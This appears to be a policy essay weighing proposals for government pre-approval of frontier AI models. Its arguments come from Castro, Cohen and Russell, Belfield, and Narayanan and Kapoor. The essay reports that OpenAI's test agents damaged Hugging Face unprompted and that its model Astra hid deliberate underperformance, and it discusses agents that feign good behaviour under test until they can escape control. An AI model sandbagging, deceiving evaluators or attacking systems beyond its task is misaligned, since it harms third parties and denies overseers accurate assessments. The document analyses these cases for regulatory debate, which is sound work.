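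Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model if it met a high burden of proof. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. It would also have to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold of over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed did not cause harm on that scale. A developer's doubt about what its model can do, like OpenAI's about Astra on August 7, would probably not persuade a judge on its own.

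In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, opposes approval before release. He argues that AI models are closer to software or speech than to drugs, and that the United States has long preferred to punish harmful speech after the fact. He also expects delays, since developers work in cycles of months while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He argues that a permission system would give politicians power over companies they dislike, and that developers abroad would keep publishing weights that anyone could download. He would prefer to spend more on CAISI's voluntary testing and on repairing insecure software.

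Castro's best point is about foreign models. An American authority cannot keep an ability from criminals if they can download a comparable foreign model for free, so approval could at most delay their access. The delay may still be useful. If a foreign model with Astra's abilities appeared six months after Astra, the organisations with early access would have had six months to repair their systems.

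His other arguments are easier to answer. Unlike a book, Astra can take over a computer by itself. A law could limit reviews to 30 days so that developers wouldn't wait as long as aircraft makers do. Political interference also happened without a formal approval system, about a month after his article appeared. He and Sexton agree that CAISI, which has a budget of $15 million, needs more money. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year.

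Others would refuse permission in some cases unless a developer could show that its system was safe. Michael Cohen, Stuart Russell and colleagues made the best-known argument for this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), which concerns agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. Such an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it could no longer be stopped. A test that gave it a real opportunity to escape human control would be dangerous, and testers would learn little from one that didn't. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

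Some later evidence supports both halves of this dilemma. OpenAI's test agents did real damage at Hugging Face, and Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when OpenAI pushed it to. But investigators could still stop and study these systems, and OpenAI learned a good deal from the tests, although they were imperfect. A regulator would also have to decide which planned models count as sufficiently capable before anyone has trained them, and developers are bad at forecasting specific abilities.

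Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that governments usually use training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability, because people often learn what a model can do only after its training or release. Under his proposal, a developer might eventually need a regulator's permission before a very large training run, as with some high-risk biological experiments, and could proceed only if the regulator was satisfied that the risk was low. This would prevent some accidents during training that a check before release would miss. But the developer would have to show that the risk was low before training, when it knew least about the model.

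Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter bill. It would pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that such models would then need government approval before deployment. The bill was still in committee in November. Its threshold also triggers extra duties in the EU.

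In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether anyone can certify a model as safe, arguing that safety depends mostly on how people use it. On this view, approving the model alone would give false assurance. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish the two. A model that refused both requests would be useless, so the better defence against fraud usually lies outside the model, for example in email systems that scan for malicious links.

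Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the same weights can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, as OpenAI's comparison with its ChatGPT set-up showed after the Hugging Face breach. Their argument is less convincing for abilities that are dangerous in many settings. Defenders can filter fraudulent emails, but they can't quickly repair every browser that Astra might break into. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so checking users' intentions would not have prevented the breach. An authority could accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view by approving a named product, with its tools, safeguards and permitted users, and requiring a new application if the company wanted to sell the same model in another form.
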